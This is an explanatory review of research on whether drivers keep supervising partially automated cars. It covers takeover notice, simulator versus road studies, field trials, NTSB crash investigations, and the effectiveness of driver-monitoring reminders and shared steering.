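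Resting demanded the least mental effort of the three, so the effort a side task requires doesn't predict how much harm it does. This fits Young and Stanton's theory that people's capacity for attention shrinks when they have little to do. But drivers who had their eyes closed also had to find out what was on the road before they could respond, and some of them may have been close to sleep.

The RMIT researchers also found that drivers who had driven less than 20,000 kilometres responded more slowly and less effectively. The distance people had driven mattered more than how long they had held a licence. Someone who relies on automation for most of their driving from the start could hold a licence for years and still have little practice.

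#### A passenger in the next seat

Some pairs in the passenger study played cards or chess, did crosswords or watched films. On the routine trips, the driver had to request control in time to leave the motorway, and the car then took ten seconds to transfer it. On the first trip, 5 of the 17 drivers missed their exit. Two asked for control too late. The other three never asked, and a researcher stopped the simulation after several more minutes of automated driving.

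Those three drivers had to decide for themselves when to take over, so they did not ignore a takeover request. Their cases show what can happen when an absorbed driver gets no prompt. On average, drivers who left at the correct exit asked for control just after the one-mile sign, which gave them roughly 50 seconds at 70 mph.

Passengers also helped by watching for the exit, reminding drivers to check for hazards and looking after things the drivers had been holding. One passenger thought their company had kept the driver awake. Large and colleagues did not test drivers alone on the same trips, so they could not measure whether passengers did more good than harm.

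### How much notice is enough?

Researchers call the time between a takeover request and the point where the automation reaches its limit the time budget. Liang and colleagues divide it into the driver's takeover time and a takeover buffer, which is whatever remains for avoiding the hazard:

time budget = takeover time + takeover buffer

A calculation shows why the buffer matters. Suppose the car is doing 70 mph towards a stationary lorry and does not slow down until the driver brakes. The car needs about 163 metres to stop if the driver brakes gently, at 3 metres per second squared, and about 82 metres if the driver brakes hard, at 6 metres per second squared.

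| Notice | Distance to the lorry | Latest time to start braking gently | Latest time to start braking hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 156 metres | Already too late | 2.4 seconds |
| 7 seconds | 219 metres | 1.8 seconds | 4.4 seconds |
| 10 seconds | 313 metres | 4.8 seconds | 7.4 seconds |
| 60 seconds | 1,878 metres | 54.8 seconds | 57.4 seconds |

With 7 seconds' notice, a driver who takes the average 2.7 seconds to respond can still stop, but not gently. The driver could also steer around the lorry, which takes less distance but requires checking the next lane.

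Experimenters have often given drivers 7 seconds' notice, which may be too short. Gold and colleagues, whose 2013 experiment helped to popularise the figure, found that drivers given 7 seconds were still poorly aware of the situation. In the experiments that Liang and colleagues tabulate, the recommended notice ranges from 5 to 15 seconds. Nine of them compared more than one length, and in six of those the researchers recommended the longest they had tried. Longer notice was better within the range these six tested, so they can't show where the benefit ends.

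Drivers take back control more slowly when they get more notice. When Gold and colleagues raised the warning time from 5 to 7 seconds, average takeover time rose from 2.10 to 2.89 seconds, so the 2 extra seconds of warning left drivers only about 1.2 more seconds after taking over.

Liang and colleagues propose that takeovers improve with more notice up to a point and then gradually get worse, because drivers may treat a very early request as a false alarm. The improvement has better support than the decline. This pattern is a hypothesis that they did not fit to data, and they expect the decline to be mostly in convenience and comfort. In one study they cite, older people preferred 45 seconds of notice to 15.

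#### Notice that adapts to the driver

No single warning time suits every driver, so a car might estimate how long its driver will take and request the takeover earlier when necessary. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) explored this idea with 57 drivers at Delft in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*. Each driver took over nine times at 100 km/h, in three levels of traffic and after an easy, moderate or hard memory task. The car always issued the request 7 seconds before it would have hit an obstacle, which the driver had to avoid by changing lanes.

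Every driver avoided the obstacle, but heavier traffic made them brake harder and feel less safe. Takeovers were smoothest and most satisfying with a buffer of 5 to 6 seconds, though even then drivers tended to say they would have liked more time.

However, everyone had 7 seconds, so the buffer depended on how quickly each driver responded. Drivers with a buffer of 5 to 6 seconds had responded within 1 to 2 seconds. These quick responders had better takeovers in these conditions, but the slow drivers may also have been less skilled or have faced heavier traffic. The experiment therefore does not show that a slow driver would do equally well if the car asked earlier.

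The researchers used the drivers' preferences to derive a rule for how much notice the car should give. The car predicts the takeover time, then adds 6.35 seconds if the prediction is 3 seconds or less, and 5.30 seconds if it is more. The rule came closer than a fixed 7 seconds to the notice drivers said they wanted, with an average error 13% lower.

That is a modest improvement over a weak alternative. Most drivers wanted more than 7 seconds, so a longer fixed notice might have done as well, and the researchers tested the rule on the same drivers whose preferences had produced it. The rule also shortens the notice oddly, from 9.35 seconds for a driver predicted to take 3.0 seconds to 8.4 for one predicted to take 3.1. None of the drivers tried a car that adapted its notice, so the effect on actual takeovers is unknown.

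### What longer notice cannot fix

Longer notice helps when the point where the car must hand back control is predictable. Eriksson argues that there is no good reason to give short notice of roadworks or the end of a motorway, since digital maps can already show where they are. A minute's notice would be long enough for even the slowest takeover in the Southampton experiment, and would give drivers time to put a laptop away and check the mirrors.

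Liang and colleagues accept that adaptive notice is of little use when another vehicle suddenly cuts in front of the car, because the car has to react immediately. In a silent failure, the car never asks the driver to take over, so the length of the notice makes no difference.

Drivers also have to use the time they are given. Many in the five-day Nottingham study spent part of their minute's notice on their phones, and a driver who is asleep may not respond however early the warning comes. Repeated or stronger warnings might help with both problems, but earlier warnings alone would not.

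Extra warning time lets drivers learn where the other cars are, but it gives them no driving practice. The car could perhaps hand back control gradually, or keep correcting the driver's steering for the first half-minute.

In some situations, asking the driver to take over may be the wrong response. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* describes a study in which some drivers pressed the brake after a request, which counts as taking over by the usual definition, but did nothing else to avoid a collision. The paper also cites researchers who found that drivers could almost never regain stable control in certain situations, and who recommended that the car stop by itself in those cases without issuing a request.

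## Do drivers on real roads behave the same way?

Some drivers on real roads also become less attentive. In the most detailed field trials, drivers using partial automation eventually spent more time on phones, food and other side tasks than when they drove by hand. Other road studies found no clear increase, and in one project drivers seemed to pay more attention with the automation on. The studies measured different things, which explains much, but not all, of the disagreement.

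### How a simulator could mislead

The most obvious problem with simulators is that participants know they are in no danger. IEEE Spectrum's *Testing Trust in Autonomous Vehicles through Suspension of Disbelief*, an article about research at Stanford University, argues that simulations therefore do not test people's reactions accurately. People who feel safe should be readier to put on a film and in less of a hurry to take back control, so simulators probably exaggerate both tendencies.

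Participants may also do what they think the researchers want, so the instructions can bias the results in either direction. At Leeds, where the researchers supplied films, this would have made drivers look away more. In the Japanese experiment, where the researchers told drivers to monitor the system, it would have made them look away less.

Most simulator sessions are short, so they probably make drivers look more careful than they would become over time. In the Nottingham study, for example, side tasks took up more of drivers' attention by the end of the week.

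Automation is also new to most participants, which could bias the results either way. Some people watch an unfamiliar system closely because they don't yet trust it, while others are eager to do things other than drive. Inexperience probably makes takeovers slower and clumsier than they would be after months of practice.

Since these biases pull in different directions, researchers can learn their combined effect only by comparing simulators with real roads.

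### Taking over in a simulator and in a Tesla

Eriksson distinguishes two kinds of simulator validity. A simulator has absolute validity if an effect is the same size in it as on the road, and relative validity if the effect has the same direction and a similar relative size. Suppose reading delays a takeover by 1.5 seconds in a simulator and by 1 second on the road. The simulator would overstate the delay, but researchers could still use it to find out which activities slow drivers down.

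To check the Southampton simulator against real driving, Eriksson repeated the unhurried-takeover experiment on two English motorways, the M40 and M42. Twelve people drove a Tesla Model S with Autopilot switched on. An iPad beside the instrument display gave the same messages as in the simulator. The table compares these twelve drivers with the 26 in the simulator when the simulator group had nothing to read.

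| Measure | Simulator | Road |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to resume control | 4.6 seconds | 3.1 seconds |
| Longest time to resume control | 25.8 seconds | 15.4 seconds |
| Median time to hand over control | 4.2 seconds | 3.2 seconds |
| Longest time to hand over control | 23.9 seconds | 25.2 seconds |

Drivers on the road typically resumed control about 1.5 seconds sooner than those in the simulator, as we would expect if real danger makes people respond faster. But drivers in the simulator had to press a touchscreen button to take over, whereas the Tesla drivers could brake, steer or push a stalk. The Tesla drivers had also taken extra training and had used driver assistance before. Eriksson thought these differences mattered less than being on a real road, because two earlier studies of other in-car tasks had also found that people responded faster on the road.

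Eriksson concluded that the simulator had relative validity, mainly because takeover times in the two settings had a correlation of 0.97. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the two groups were different people, matched by age, sex and driving experience, and Eriksson sorted each group's times from shortest to longest before comparing them. Any two lists sorted this way rise together, so the correlation was bound to be high. It does suggest that the times were spread similarly, with many quick takeovers and a few slow ones. A better test would be to change something, such as giving drivers a magazine, and see whether that had a similar effect in both settings.

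The experiment also provides little evidence about supervision. The messages arrived less than a minute apart, and an experimenter and a safety driver were in the car with the drivers, so they had little opportunity to stop paying attention.

### Cars with a hidden driver

Some researchers take people into real traffic in a car that seems to drive itself but has a hidden human driver. This lets them study automation that is not yet on sale, or that would be unsafe to test on the public.

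At Stanford, a partition separated the driver from the participant, who rode as a passenger. The consent form said that a licensed driver would operate the car at all times, but 8 of the 35 participants believed the car was driving itself. According to IEEE Spectrum, the researchers came to suspect this only when they reviewed the video. They thought participants had responded in much the same way whether or not they knew about the driver, so the method may work even when it doesn't fully convince participants.

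Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues used a hidden driver to study conditional automation in Dutch traffic jams (*How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*). Eight professional driving assessors sat in the back of a Renault Espace with a dummy steering wheel and a live view of the road on a screen, and thought aloud during the drive. Although conditional automation allows drivers to look away, the assessors kept checking the traffic and planning for trouble. They received 88 takeover requests, and they also took back control 43 times without a request.

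This is weak evidence about ordinary drivers. The researchers told the assessors that their main task was to monitor the system, and the assessors knew that the automation was simulated. An experimenter sat next to them and reminded them to keep talking. The assessors also judge other people's driving for a living. The study shows that skilled people can stay attentive in traffic when asked to, in sessions that averaged over an hour.

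Earlier hidden-driver studies, which Bazilinskyy and colleagues summarise, are more useful for checking simulator results. Drivers responded faster over several rides, as they did over the week in Nottingham. After a takeover, they needed at least 15 seconds before they looked at the road as much as in normal manual driving. This fits the simulator evidence that drivers can have control of the car for some time before they drive normally.

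### Four weeks in a Volvo

Researchers have lent people cars fitted with cameras and let them drive as usual, to find out what drivers do without an experimenter in the car. In *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (Reagan, Teoh and colleagues, 2021), ten volunteers drove a Volvo S90 with Pilot Assist, a partial automation system. The researchers came mainly from MIT and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers.

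IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* reports that at first there was little or no difference between manual and automated driving in how often drivers used electronics or took both hands off the wheel. After a month, drivers were more than twice as likely to do these things while using Pilot Assist as they had been at the start.

The researchers then extended the trial to 29 drivers in three groups around Boston. *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) describes the results, and the journal version is *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025). Group A is the original ten drivers, so only groups B and C provide new evidence. The analysis covers about 139 hours of driving at over 25 mph on motorways and similar roads.

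Analysts watched the video and recorded when drivers used their hands and eyes for activities such as eating, grooming, using a phone or adjusting the controls. The table gives the percentage of driving time these activities took up and each group's total time using Pilot Assist.

| Group and period | Side tasks, manual | Side tasks, Pilot Assist | Hours of Pilot Assist |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, weeks 1 and 2 | 12.1% | 5.7% | 1.6 |
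| A, weeks 3 and 4 | 16.8% | 18.8% | 1.0 |
| B, weeks 1 and 2 | 12.8% | 7.4% | 2.4 |
| B, weeks 3 and 4 | 9.6% | 24.7% | 0.6 |
| C, weeks 1 and 2 | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.0 |
| C, weeks 3 and 4 | 18.7% | 33.7% | 7.9 |

In the first two weeks, Groups A and B spent less time on side tasks with Pilot Assist than when driving by hand, but in the last two weeks they spent more. Group C spent about a third of its time with Pilot Assist on side tasks from the beginning, and that share barely changed.

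The pattern in groups A and B is what we would expect if drivers grew complacent, but it is based on very little driving. In the last two weeks, the ten drivers in group B used Pilot Assist for a total of about 36 minutes and spent around nine of those minutes on side tasks, so one long side task could have changed the result. Reagan and colleagues estimated that group B's odds of doing a side task with Pilot Assist, meaning the time spent on side tasks divided by the rest of the time, were 4.4 times as high in the second half as in the first. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2 to 15.8. For group A, the increase in the odds was not statistically significant.

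Group C's results are based on much more driving, nearly 26 hours with Pilot Assist, but still only nine drivers. In the first two weeks, these drivers' odds of doing a side task were 2.25 times as high with Pilot Assist as in manual driving. In the last two weeks, the odds were still higher with Pilot Assist, but the difference was not significant once the researchers accounted for repeated observations of the same drivers.

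Group C's figures don't measure how long its members looked away from the road, because holding a phone counted as a side task. They held a phone for 9% of all their driving time, compared with 1.9% in group A and 0.8% in group B, but manipulated one for only 0.5%. Someone with a phone in one hand is less ready to steer but may still be watching the road, so group C probably spent well below a third of its driving time looking away.

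#### Why the groups differed

The groups differed in at least four ways besides the people in them. Volvo dealers updated the software twice during the project without being asked by the researchers. The first update, before group B, kept the steering on in places where it used to cut out. The second, before group C, made the warnings to hold the wheel more insistent.

The researchers also changed the training. For groups A and B, they stressed Pilot Assist's limits and the conditions it was designed for, but for group C they emphasised its benefits. They changed the recruitment rules too, and group C drove more than twice as long as either of the other groups.

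Reagan and colleagues suggest in the 2025 paper that group C's heavy motorway driving gave its members a lot of early experience on roads where the system worked well. This is plausible, because they could have come to trust the system within days instead of weeks. Their introduction to the system could matter just as much, although five-minute briefings made no significant difference to mind-wandering in the Japanese simulator. The trial can't separate these explanations, because group C differed from group A in all of these ways.

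Hands-free driving also varied between the groups, even though the system required hands on the wheel. With Pilot Assist, hands-free time rose from 0.5% to 6.2% in group A and from 1.5% to 2.0% in group C, while group B almost never let go of the wheel.

When the Volvo controlled only its speed, drivers showed no consistent change in side tasks compared with manual driving. The Leeds experiments found a similar contrast, with a large increase in film watching only when the car took over the steering. The agreement is encouraging because the settings were so different, but neither study provides strong statistical evidence for the contrast.

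### A larger study around Washington

*Naturalistic Study of Level 2 Driving Automation Functions* (Russell, Blanco and colleagues, 2018), the largest of these road studies, found no such increase. The researchers, working for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, lent ten cars (Audis, Infinitis, Mercedes, Teslas and Volvos) to 120 drivers for four weeks each. The drivers covered 216,585 miles, about a third of them with both steering and speed automated.

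The researchers checked 15-second clips for anything the driver was doing besides driving. They found no significant difference between clips with no automation, with one function on and with both on, after allowing for the road, weather, traffic and driver. If automation had no effect, differences at least this large would arise by chance 5.06% of the time, just above the usual 5% cut-off, so the result is not strong evidence that automation makes no difference.

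In clips with a side task, drivers looked away from the road 13.2% of the time with both functions on and 11.7% with neither on. That difference was not significant either. Both figures are far below those from Nottingham, where drivers were allowed to look away.

Russell and colleagues defined side tasks very broadly. The most common was talking to a passenger. The second most common was adjusting or checking the instrument panel, which drivers did in about 18% of clips with both functions on. This may well have been part of supervising, since the panel showed whether the automation was working. Counting conversation and instrument checks together with texting makes it harder to detect a change in the activities that matter most.

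The study also found no sign that behaviour got worse over the four weeks. This conflicts with the results for groups A and B in the Boston trial, but both studies may have had too little data on each driver to measure change. Russell and colleagues had 1,295 clips in which both functions were on. Each clip lasted 15 seconds, so the total was about five and a half hours, or less than three minutes per driver.

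In 19% of those clips, drivers were using the automation in rain, on an unsuitable road or with both hands off the wheel. More than half of these cases involved unsuitable roads. A driver can still be attentive on an unsuitable road, so the 19% figure measures misuse more than inattention.

### Studies that found attentive drivers

Fridman and colleagues at MIT reported in 2019 that people using Tesla's Autopilot remained functionally vigilant, meaning roughly that they handled difficult situations and were sensible about when to use the automation. This finding is about whether drivers coped, not how often they looked away. In the earlier worked example, a driver who looked away for half of the trip still caught 65% of failures, so a researcher who watched that driver handle a few dozen problems would see mostly successes.

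Fridman and colleagues examined moments when drivers took back control. This works well for finding problems that drivers caught, but it can miss errors that nobody noticed and that did no harm. Later research was less reassuring. According to Reagan and colleagues, Morando and others found much more hands-free driving in Teslas than the Boston researchers saw in their Volvos.

A University of Utah project, *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers' Experiences and Behavior Under Partial Vehicle Automation* (Strayer, Cooper and colleagues, 2023), measured how much attention driving took up. It combined an on-road experiment, weeks of ordinary commuting and a series of surveys. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, the American charity that published the work, says 30 people aged 18 to 55 took part, each driving one of five car models.

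In the experiment, participants drove on two stretches of motorway, with and without partial automation, and repeated the drives after six to eight weeks with the car. While they drove, researchers recorded the electrical activity of their brains and measured how quickly they responded to a simple signal. Slower responses suggest that driving is taking up more of a person's attention.

By this measure, drivers paid more attention to driving with the automation on than without it. After six to eight weeks, their attention while using the automation had fallen significantly on the simpler motorway. The brain recordings showed no sign of lower attention or workload with the automation on.

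The responses to the signal fit the view that supervising is hard work. But a response test measures how busy people are, not what they are attending to, so a high workload does not prove that drivers were supervising well. A researcher was also in the car, which probably discouraged drivers from picking up a phone.

The commuting part of the project removes that problem. Cooper, Crabtree and colleagues also published it as a journal article, *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation*. Drivers used the automation more than 70% of the time and were less likely to use it when driving was more demanding. The car issued more warnings as the weeks went by, which Strayer and colleagues took as a sign that drivers had become more relaxed about monitoring.

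Side tasks also increased over the weeks, but the increase did not depend on whether the automation was on. Drivers may therefore have been getting used to the car or the cameras, rather than relying too much on the automation. In the surveys, however, participants said they did more unrelated activities when using automation and became more comfortable letting their minds wander. Video of side tasks would not show mind-wandering, so drivers could have been less attentive than they looked.

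### How much of the conflict is real?

Most of these results can be true together, even where they differ on workload, side tasks and successful interventions. A driver can find supervising tiring, hold a phone for part of the trip and still catch most of the car's errors.

The evidence conflicts on whether automation makes people do more side tasks. Researchers watched video of ordinary driving in Boston, Washington and Utah, and only the Boston researchers found a clear increase linked to automation. One possible reason is that drivers choose when to switch it on. In Russell and colleagues' study, they used it less in heavy traffic, in rain and away from motorways. People probably also eat and check their phones more when the road is quiet, and might do so with or without automation. A simple comparison would then show more side tasks with automation on, even if the road conditions were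 the cause.

Russell and colleagues adjusted for these conditions, and the Utah researchers compared drivers with several benchmarks. The Boston researchers included only fast driving on motorways and similar roads. This removes part of the problem, but motorway traffic can still be light or heavy.

Another road study shows how much the choice of comparison can matter. When driving manually, drivers moved their heads less in the baseline phase than in the later phase, when they also used automation. They may have been switching the automation off when they needed to look around. The study found no change in head movements over 12 weeks, but head position turned out to be a poor measure of attention.

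Choice of road can't easily explain the change in groups A and B, though. These drivers did more side tasks with Pilot Assist in the second half of the trial than in the first, and road conditions could account for this only if they had started using it on much quieter roads. Chance is a more likely alternative, because there are so few hours of data. Choice of road could explain more of group C's difference, which is based on more driving.

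These studies give reason to expect that some drivers will do more side tasks with partial automation, especially after using it a lot, but they don't support a single estimate of the increase. They also don't suggest that most drivers supervising on real roads behave like the Leeds drivers, who were allowed to watch films.

### Crash investigations

Crash investigators can sometimes establish where a driver was looking in the last few seconds before a crash. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined two crashes from early 2024 in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026). In both, a Ford Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free partial automation, hit a stationary vehicle at night at over 70 mph. Neither the driver nor the car braked or steered.

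In San Antonio, the Ford hit a Honda that had stopped in the middle lane of a motorway, killing the Honda's driver. The road was straight and lit, and the Honda would have been in view for about 12 seconds. Another driver had changed lanes to avoid it shortly before. The Ford driver was following directions to a charging station on the central screen. The car warned the driver twice about looking away, 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash. During the last five seconds, the driver looked ahead for no more than about a second in total, in short glances between longer looks at the screen.

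In Philadelphia, two people died when a Ford hit a car that had stopped behind another in the left lane. The in-car camera system recorded the driver as looking ahead for all of the last five seconds before the crash. But a photograph taken two seconds before impact shows the driver holding what looks like a phone above the steering wheel. The software had apparently classified looking towards the phone as looking at the road.

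The NTSB concluded that both drivers had relied too much on the automation, and called this complacency. There is strong evidence that the drivers were inattentive, at least in San Antonio, but weaker evidence that automation was the cause, because people also stare at maps and phones when driving by hand. Ford's system records gaze only while BlueCruise is on, so investigators could not check whether the San Antonio driver behaved differently without it. They based their conclusion on the driver's pattern of brief glances at the road, the earlier warnings, and signs that the driver understood the system's limits.

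The Philadelphia crash had several other possible causes. Investigators estimated the driver's blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, around twice the legal limit of 0.08. The car was doing about 72 mph through roadworks with a 45 mph limit. At 45 mph, the driver would have had nearly eight seconds to see the stopped car instead of about five.

Reagan and colleagues note that drivers' inattention also played a major part in several earlier fatal crashes that the agency investigated. But investigators study crashes because someone died, so they don't see drivers who looked away and came to no harm, or who looked up in time. Investigations can therefore show that inattention contributes to crashes with partial automation, but not how common it is or how often it leads to harm.

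### Crash rates and insurance data

Since 2021, NHTSA has required manufacturers to report serious crashes in which partial automation was on within 30 seconds of impact. The reports are a poor basis for a crash rate because manufacturers do not always find out about crashes. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash about two weeks later, when the driver posted about it on an online forum. Ford reported 35 crashes between July 2021 and December 2025, three of them fatal. NTSB found that manufacturers differ in how they learn about crashes and how many they report, so a company could have a low total because it did not find out about many of its crashes.

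Studies of crash records and insurance data have repeatedly found better results for cars with crash-avoidance features, such as automatic emergency braking, than for similar cars without them. Reagan and colleagues wrote in 2024 that it was still unclear whether drivers were safer with partial automation than without it. One reason was that in 2022 only about 4% of registered vehicles in the United States had both automated speed control and lane centring.

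More insurance claims data would help establish whether cars sold with partial automation crash less, but claims alone can't isolate the effect of complacency. An insurer may know that a car had the system but not whether it was on or where the driver was looking. Cars with partial automation usually have emergency braking too, and their buyers may drive differently from other people.

Russell and colleagues did know whether the automation was on. They found 0.18 crashes or near-crashes per 1,000 miles with both functions on, compared with 0.16 with neither on and drivers going faster than 40 mph. The difference was not statistically significant, and the two rates come from only 13 and 7 events. The true rate with automation could plausibly be anywhere from about half to almost three times the rate without it. The only crash with both functions on was a low-speed collision with a toll gate,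 and the driver was not distracted.

Partial automation may prevent some crashes by keeping distracted drivers in their lane, but it may also cause some by encouraging drivers to become distracted. If the two effects were the same size, the overall crash rate would not change, so even a precise measurement of it would not show that drivers were supervising less.

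## What keeps drivers supervising?

Reminders can bring a driver's eyes back to the road, but nobody has shown that any countermeasure keeps people supervising well through months of ordinary driving. Reminders have the best evidence from real roads, though it includes signs that drivers learn to work around them. The experiments described below on prompts, driver training and a display for silent failures all took place in simulators. The evidence on shared steering comes from a survey of what owners said they would do.

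### What the car can check

Driver monitoring infers attention from the driver's hands or eyes. Some cars have a steering wheel sensor that measures turning force or detects touch, and others have a camera that tracks the driver's eyes or head. The table shows how a turning-force sensor and a camera would respond to four drivers, assuming each works as designed and is the car's only monitoring sensor.

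| What the driver is doing | Turning-force sensor | Camera |
|---|---|---|
| Watching the road with a hand resting still on the wheel | Reminder | No reminder |
| Watching the road with both hands in their lap | Reminder | No reminder |
| Reading a phone and nudging the wheel now and then | No reminder | Reminder |
| Facing the road with a hand moving the wheel, but thinking about work | No reminder | No reminder |

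The camera does better because supervision depends mainly on looking. It still misses the last driver, and real cameras make mistakes that this table leaves out. In the Philadelphia crash, Ford's software had apparently counted looking towards a phone as looking at the road. CNN (2026) reported that the NTSB found the driver monitoring ineffective because it missed glances away from the road. The NTSB recommended better detection of distraction and stronger federal standards for partial automation. But detection isn't always the problem, since the driver in San Antonio crashed despite two warnings.

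Reminders based on gaze got drivers on the Swedish test track to watch the road more, but more than a quarter of them still hit the obstacle.

### A month of reminders

Most reminders start gently, to avoid annoying attentive drivers or startling them into swerving, and escalate if the driver does not respond. The later stages usually add sounds or vibration, because a driver who is looking elsewhere will miss a message on a screen. Older experiments for NHTSA also found that the most effective signals for returning control to the driver were not purely visual. If the driver ignores every reminder, some cars slow down and then prevent the driver from switching the automation back on, which is called a lockout.

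In *Finding windows of opportunity* (2025), Mueller, Gershon and colleagues studied how people adapt to such a system. They followed 14 drivers, 12 of them men, for a month with a 2020 Tesla Model 3. None had used partial automation before, and each had an hour and a half of instruction, mostly on the road. Autopilot used the turning force on the steering wheel to assess whether drivers were attentive. It did not use the car's driver-facing camera for monitoring at the time. The software dated from 2021 and 2022, so newer Teslas may behave differently.

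| Stage | What the driver sees | What the driver hears | What the car does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Small grey icon of hands on a wheel, a request to turn the wheel slightly, flashing blue light | Nothing | Drives on |
| 2 | Red icon, faster flashing | One short tone | Drives on |
| 3 | Red icon, faster flashing | Two short tones | Drives on |
| 4 | Large red icon and a message that automated steering is unavailable for the rest of the drive | Continuous tone | Slows down, then locks the driver out for the rest of the trip |

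The first stage was silent, so someone looking down at a phone could easily miss it. In the 72 sequences that went beyond this stage, it lasted 13 seconds on average, long enough for a car at 70 mph to travel about 410 metres.

Drivers got 3,858 reminders in 12,161 miles with Autopilot on, or about one every three miles. They cleared 98% of the reminders during the first stage. The table compares the first and last weeks.

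| Measure | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders cleared at the first stage, per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Reminders that escalated, per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Average length of a first-stage reminder | 3.45 seconds | 3.08 seconds |
| Average time to put a hand on the wheel, if both were off | 2.77 seconds | 2.81 seconds |
| Reminders that began with a hand already on the wheel | 80% | 43% |
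| Lockouts | 9 | 1 |

Mueller and colleagues concluded that drivers had learned the timing of the reminders and used it to choose when to do other things. By the end of the month, drivers cleared reminders about 0.4 seconds sooner and let far fewer escalate, but those with both hands off the wheel got no faster at putting one back. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from learning how to clear a reminder, such as how hard to nudge the wheel, rather than from being more ready to drive.

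Other changes were less welcome. Around first-stage reminders, the share of time drivers had no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points from the first week to the fourth. The share of time they spent looking at neither the road nor the car's display rose by 9 points, as did the share spent on activities unrelated to driving. After a reminder ended, drivers who let go of the wheel did so about a second sooner than in the first week.

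Some of the early reminders went to drivers who were holding the wheel still, because the sensor registered only movement. This seems to have happened less as the month went on, while the share of reminders that began with both hands off the wheel rose from about 20% to 57%. Given the overall reminder rates, hands-off reminders rose from roughly 50 to 190 per 1,000 miles.

The study does not show that the reminders caused drivers to look away more, because nobody drove the same car without them. Drivers in Boston also did more side tasks as they got used to a different system. Without reminders, the Tesla drivers might have been even less attentive. The researchers also examined only the moments around reminders, so they could not tell how attention changed over whole trips. In about a third of the first-stage cases, they could not judge where the driver was looking, for reasons including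 darkness and sunglasses.

#### Lockouts

Four of the 14 drivers accounted for all 16 lockouts, and one of them had 12. Three of the four tried to switch Autopilot back on afterwards, in two cases after only two seconds, so the slowdown alone might not have stopped them. Lockouts became rarer each week, and the driver who had the most also grew quicker to respond to them. This suggests the penalty worked, but too much of the evidence comes from one person to conclude much about drivers in general.

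Drivers had at least one hand on the wheel when the first reminder appeared in eight of the nine lockout sequences where the researchers could see their hands. A driver can evidently keep a hand on the wheel and still let a series of warnings run to the end.

Most drivers seem to accept reminders and lockouts. *Habits, attitudes and expectations of regular users of partial driving* (2024), a survey of people with Tesla, General Motors and Nissan systems, found that most drivers said these safeguards were helpful and made them feel safer, though some were annoyed by them and tried to get round them. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* calls for stronger safeguards because drivers adapt to the existing ones. Mueller and colleagues suggested starting the reminders earlier, escalating faster, and taking account of how often a driver has needed them,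 but did not test these changes.

### Why answering a reminder is not supervising

A driver can clear a reminder without looking at the road. The Tesla drivers cleared 63% of their reminders by moving the steering wheel with their hands, 14% by turning a small scroll wheel on it, and 3% by moving the steering wheel with a knee or another part of the body. The car responded the same way to each of these actions, whether or not the driver was watching the traffic.

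The reminders drew drivers' eyes away from the road. Before a first-stage reminder, drivers spent an estimated 77% of their time looking at the road, the windows or the mirrors. During the reminder, this fell to 56%, while time looking at the car's display rose from 12% to 32%. The display was in the middle of the dashboard, so drivers had to look away from the road to read the message. Afterwards, they looked at the road about as much as they had before the reminder.

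A camera at least makes drivers look up, but a glance long enough to stop the reminders may be too short to supervise the car. Suppose a reminder appears after 5 seconds of looking away, and a driver always responds by watching the road for 1 second before looking away again. If failures leave 3 seconds to act, as in the earlier worked example, this driver misses a third of them (2 seconds in every 6). If the reminder comes after 3.4 seconds instead, as in one of the Swedish experiments, the share falls to about 9%. The safety benefit therefore depends heavily on how soon the reminder comes, even when drivers comply every time. These estimates are optimistic, because they assume that one second is enough to see what is wrong.

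Mueller and colleagues point out that no system on sale can determine what a driver is thinking. In their month-long study, reminders changed what drivers did with their hands and, briefly, their eyes. The researchers did not measure whether drivers noticed more hazards, took over better when the automation failed or had fewer crashes.

### Sharing the steering

Another approach is to let the driver and the car steer together. IIHS researchers call a system cooperative if its lane centring stays on while the driver steers within the lane, for example to leave more room when passing a lorry. The driver can then feel the car's small corrections through the wheel and already has a hand on it if something goes wrong. In other cars, steering switches the lane centring off, which supporters argue prevents confusion about whether the automation is on.

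Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Design intent gets lost in translation*, surveyed 1,260 American car owners online. The Ford and Nissan systems were cooperative, while the Tesla and General Motors systems were not. Owners watched videos of a car of their own make using partial automation in the left lane of a motorway. In the first video, the road was clear. In the second, the car overtook a pickup truck whose trailer stayed close to the lane line. In the third, the pickup and trailer swerved in and out of their lane before the car passed them.

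The researchers adjusted for what each owner would have done when driving manually. Owners of cooperative systems were 36% more likely to say they would steer to one side of the lane on the clear road, 26% more likely beside the pickup, and 29% more likely after it swerved. In the two videos with the pickup, they were also 40% and 48% less likely to say they would have no hands on the wheel. On the clear road, where supervision is most likely to lapse, the groups did not differ significantly in whether they said they would hold the wheel.

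The differences between owners in hand use are smaller than the percentages make them sound. Nearly everyone said they would hold the wheel after the pickup had swerved. Only 9% of Tesla owners, 11% of General Motors owners, 7% of Ford owners and 3% of Nissan owners said they would have no hands on it. People may also not do what they say they would. About two-thirds of the Nissan owners admitted to driving with both hands off at least sometimes, although their system required hands on the wheel.

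It is also unclear whether the steering design explains the differences. Most owners in every group believed that their system stayed on while they steered, though the Tesla and General Motors systems do not. If the design influenced owners, it did so even though many misunderstood it. The differences could also have other causes. For instance, all the Ford owners drove one of two electric models.

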